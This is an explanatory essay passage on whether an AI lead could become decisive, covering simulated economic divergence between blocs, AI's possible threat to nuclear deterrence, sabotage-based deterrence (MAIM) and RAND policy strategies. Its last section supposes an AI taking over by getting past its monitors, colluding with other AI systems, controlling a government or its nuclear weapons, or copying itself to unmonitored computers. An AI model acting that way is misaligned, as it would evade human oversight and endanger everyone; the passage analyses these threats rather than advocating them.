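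Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and starts out growing at 6% a year, while the other has 40% and starts at 4%, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. These starting rates are invented. The larger bloc has 69% of output after ten years, 93% after 16 years, and 98% after 16 and a half. Most of the divergence comes after year ten, and by the end the larger economy is growing so fast that it would soon run into physical limits.

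The leader must start with more than half of world output because all the other countries can trade with each other. The United States alone produces far less than half, but together with its allies it already produces more than half. No country makes everything it needs, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would return to its previous level in about 19 months.

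Forethought also considers whether a successful bloc would then split. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. This deterrent seems weak when the bloc is a single country, because its government can keep its regions from breaking away.

Resources in space could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest would stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources in space.

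Overtaking the rest of the world would be harder for a single company. Forethought supposes that the company buys $1 trillion of factories and machines and keeps its monopoly on the best AI for nine more months. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of such capital. To overtake it in that time, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings would bring it to $512 trillion. At the one-year doubling time that Forethought expects soon after AGI, overtaking would take almost nine years, even if the rest of the world's capital did not grow.

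### RAND's simulated economies

Sytsma's model compares two economies, one of which has a head start of 3 to 24 months in AI quality, use and hardware. Better AI spreads more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income buys hardware. This feedback widens the gaps between the economies, while copying and slow investment shrink them. Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

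| Head start | Runs in which the economies converge | Runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

Each range covers two versions of the model, one in which investment responds slowly and one in which it responds quickly. In the remaining runs the gap kept widening, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher. A longer head start therefore made the outcome more extreme but barely changed how often the economies converged.

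These percentages are not probabilities. They depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, especially for how strongly a lead in AI quality feeds on itself. That feedback was present in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Sytsma calculates its upper limit as

1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.5

The 1.4 is the yearly growth rate of software on a logarithmic scale, and the 3 is the extra speed if automation makes research four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for AI quality and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the speed-up. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 0.5, which means the gap in quality grows by about 65% a year. If rivals failed to copy only a tenth of the speed-up, the gap would grow by about 23% a year. The dispute between Hanson and Bostrom is largely about the share that rivals fail to copy, which nobody has measured.

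The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and stays under its owners' control, and it leaves out alliances. Sytsma doesn't claim that a richer country could force others to obey it.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Wealth alone has not let one nuclear power dominate another. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in an 80,000 Hours interview that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States still can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani argue that this limit will hold as long as a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back. To remove it, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons, cut them off from their commanders, or shoot them down after launch.

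*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how large a prize would justify a first strike:

smallest prize = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here I is the cost of attacking, D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation. If I is 1 and D is 100, in arbitrary units, the prize must be worth at least 102 to justify a strike when π is 50%, but only 6.3 when π is 95%. If better AI raised π, a first strike could therefore become more tempting long before it became safe.

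*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, not physics, has prevented a disarming first strike against a nuclear power, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Other satellites could use lasers to see as deep as 200 metres underwater in clear weather, and underwater drones could then follow the submarines they found. The same radar could locate missiles on trucks, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop the missiles that survived the strike.

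Winter-Levy first replies that the oceans are large and noisy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A defender can also jam sensors and play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Pimpale's satellites don't need radar to reach the submarine itself, so the physics is not a complete answer. But finding a submarine once is much easier than tracking every submarine at the same time.

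Having to destroy every submarine is a severe obstacle for an attacker. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only 60% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 99.9% chance against each. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if one escaped and missile defences stopped 95% of its warheads, ten could still get through.

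Missiles on trucks look more vulnerable, because searching satellite images for them is the kind of task AI does well. Lalwani lists cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads, and in a crisis the defender could shoot down some of the satellites.

In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. Pimpale says building interceptors becomes rational once they cost $100,000, so AI would have to make them a hundred times cheaper to justify a missile shield. The tenfold reduction Pimpale forecasts would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, without accounting for decoys or interceptors that miss.

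A cyberattack on command systems may be the most plausible way to prevent nuclear retaliation, since it would not require finding any weapons. But the attacker can't test it on the real target without revealing it. Countries can also prepare systems that retaliate automatically if their leaders are dead or cut off, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports the objection that automating nuclear decisions is highly dangerous, because a false alarm could start a war.

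Whether a lead is decisive depends largely on whether defenders can adapt as quickly as attackers improve. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and that the first of the navy's new missile submarines, begun in 2020, is due in 2031. Decoys take far less time. Rivals would also see an attacker launching thousands of satellites, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing data it already had. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would protect a country without a comparable AI industry only temporarily. That is plausible over several decades of unequal progress, but a lead of a few months would rarely be long enough to build the hardware an attacker would need.

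Fear could cause trouble much sooner by leading a government to build more weapons or prepare to launch them at the first warning. A RAND report quoted by GovExec (2018) warned that even modest improvements in tracking missiles could undermine a country's sense of security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the mere impression of such an ability could have the same effect. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more long-range weapons.

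### Deterrence by sabotage

If a decisive lead is possible, those who are behind have a reason to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a country would not make an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. Rivals would have a motive even if the leading country had no wish to dominate them, because it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone.

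The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the danger is obvious. Governments must therefore agree on what counts as a bid for dominance and be able to detect one. Satellite images can reveal a new data centre but not a better training method. If capability doubled every month, a government that debated for three months would face a system eight times as capable as the one that first worried it.

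Sytsma's simulations support the general point that a follower has to act early, although they tested economic restrictions, not attacks. In runs that would have ended in a hundredfold gap, Sytsma let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its research once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength measures prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6% of cases with it.

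*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Hendrycks and colleagues do. In its model, the loser of an AGI race can't strike back, so waiting offers no protection and each side has a reason to rush. The model assumes that the first country with AGI will dominate every domain, but a loser that still had working nuclear submarines could strike back. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that its makers can't control, could create conditions for cooperation.

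*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another critique, objects to basing peace on threats of preventive war and prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. AI 2040's *Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and others, keeps the threat but tries to remove the secret lead that would provoke an attack. It proposes that countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research so that dozens of companies can catch up, and remain able to destroy one another's computing hardware. Publication would largely solve the problem of hidden progress but would also help anyone who wanted to cheat with hidden chips.

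### RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy

In 2026 RAND published a strategy for the United States that does not assume an answer to these disputes (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*). RAND recommends keeping as many options open as possible by spending now on AI safety research, ways to monitor AI projects and verify agreements, faster-moving security agencies, and emergency plans. Which option the country should eventually choose depends on five uncertainties.

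| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous AI close? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development is easier to justify |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | Building and using it becomes more attractive | Restrain it, or find other ways to protect people |
| Can countries agree on restraint? | Cooperative limits are possible | Only coercion could impose limits |
| Can one side gain a decisive advantage? | Seeking dominance may make sense, if the country can keep its lead | Nobody can use AI to dictate terms to the world |
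| Can governments suppress AI programs? | Deterrence is possible | Others can press ahead regardless |

The options include American dominance, joint development with China, and a verified worldwide halt. The most extreme is to build fortified, self-sufficient settlements in case everything else fails. Clark, whose company Anthropic is a leading competitor, compares current American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

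Keeping every option open may be harder than it sounds, because rivals react to preparations. A government that builds enough computing power to seek dominance later may convince China that it has already decided to do so, and thus lose the chance of an agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, puts more weight on avoiding disaster than on winning, whatever course AI takes. That strategy could look less threatening to rivals, but only if they believe the government is following it.

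### When the AI itself holds the advantage

Most of these models concern countries. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, observes that private laboratories increasingly rival countries in power and reach, but a company's data centres are still on some government's territory, where police can enter them. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a takeover by AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the people who control it. An AI acting for itself would start in an even weaker position than a company, since its owner could switch it off.

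The lead-time arithmetic applies to an AI as well as to its owner. An AI inside the leading project starts with that project's lead over everyone outside. But it would first have to get past the people and monitoring systems around it, which have access to the same technology.

Competition among many similar projects is better at preventing any one of them from dominating than at protecting people from AI in general. If ten companies have equally good systems, none can dominate the others, but people could still lose control if the ten systems worked together. Kokotajlo considers such a coalition a realistic danger, but the systems would first have to find and trust one another, and each might do better by reporting the plot.

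The economic route is harder for an AI to follow alone because an AI can't legally own factories or sign treaties. It would need people to act for it, or control of a company or government that had those powers. Control of a government could also give the AI control of nuclear weapons, in which case it would not need to find any submarines.

Nuclear deterrence carries over poorly to AI because retaliation threatens cities and leaders, and an AI might care about neither. Its first data centres would also probably be in its owner's country, where cutting the power would make far more sense than firing a missile. Sabotage carries over much better, since damaging a data centre stops an AI whether or not it obeys its owner, provided that the AI has not already copied itself to unmonitored computers.
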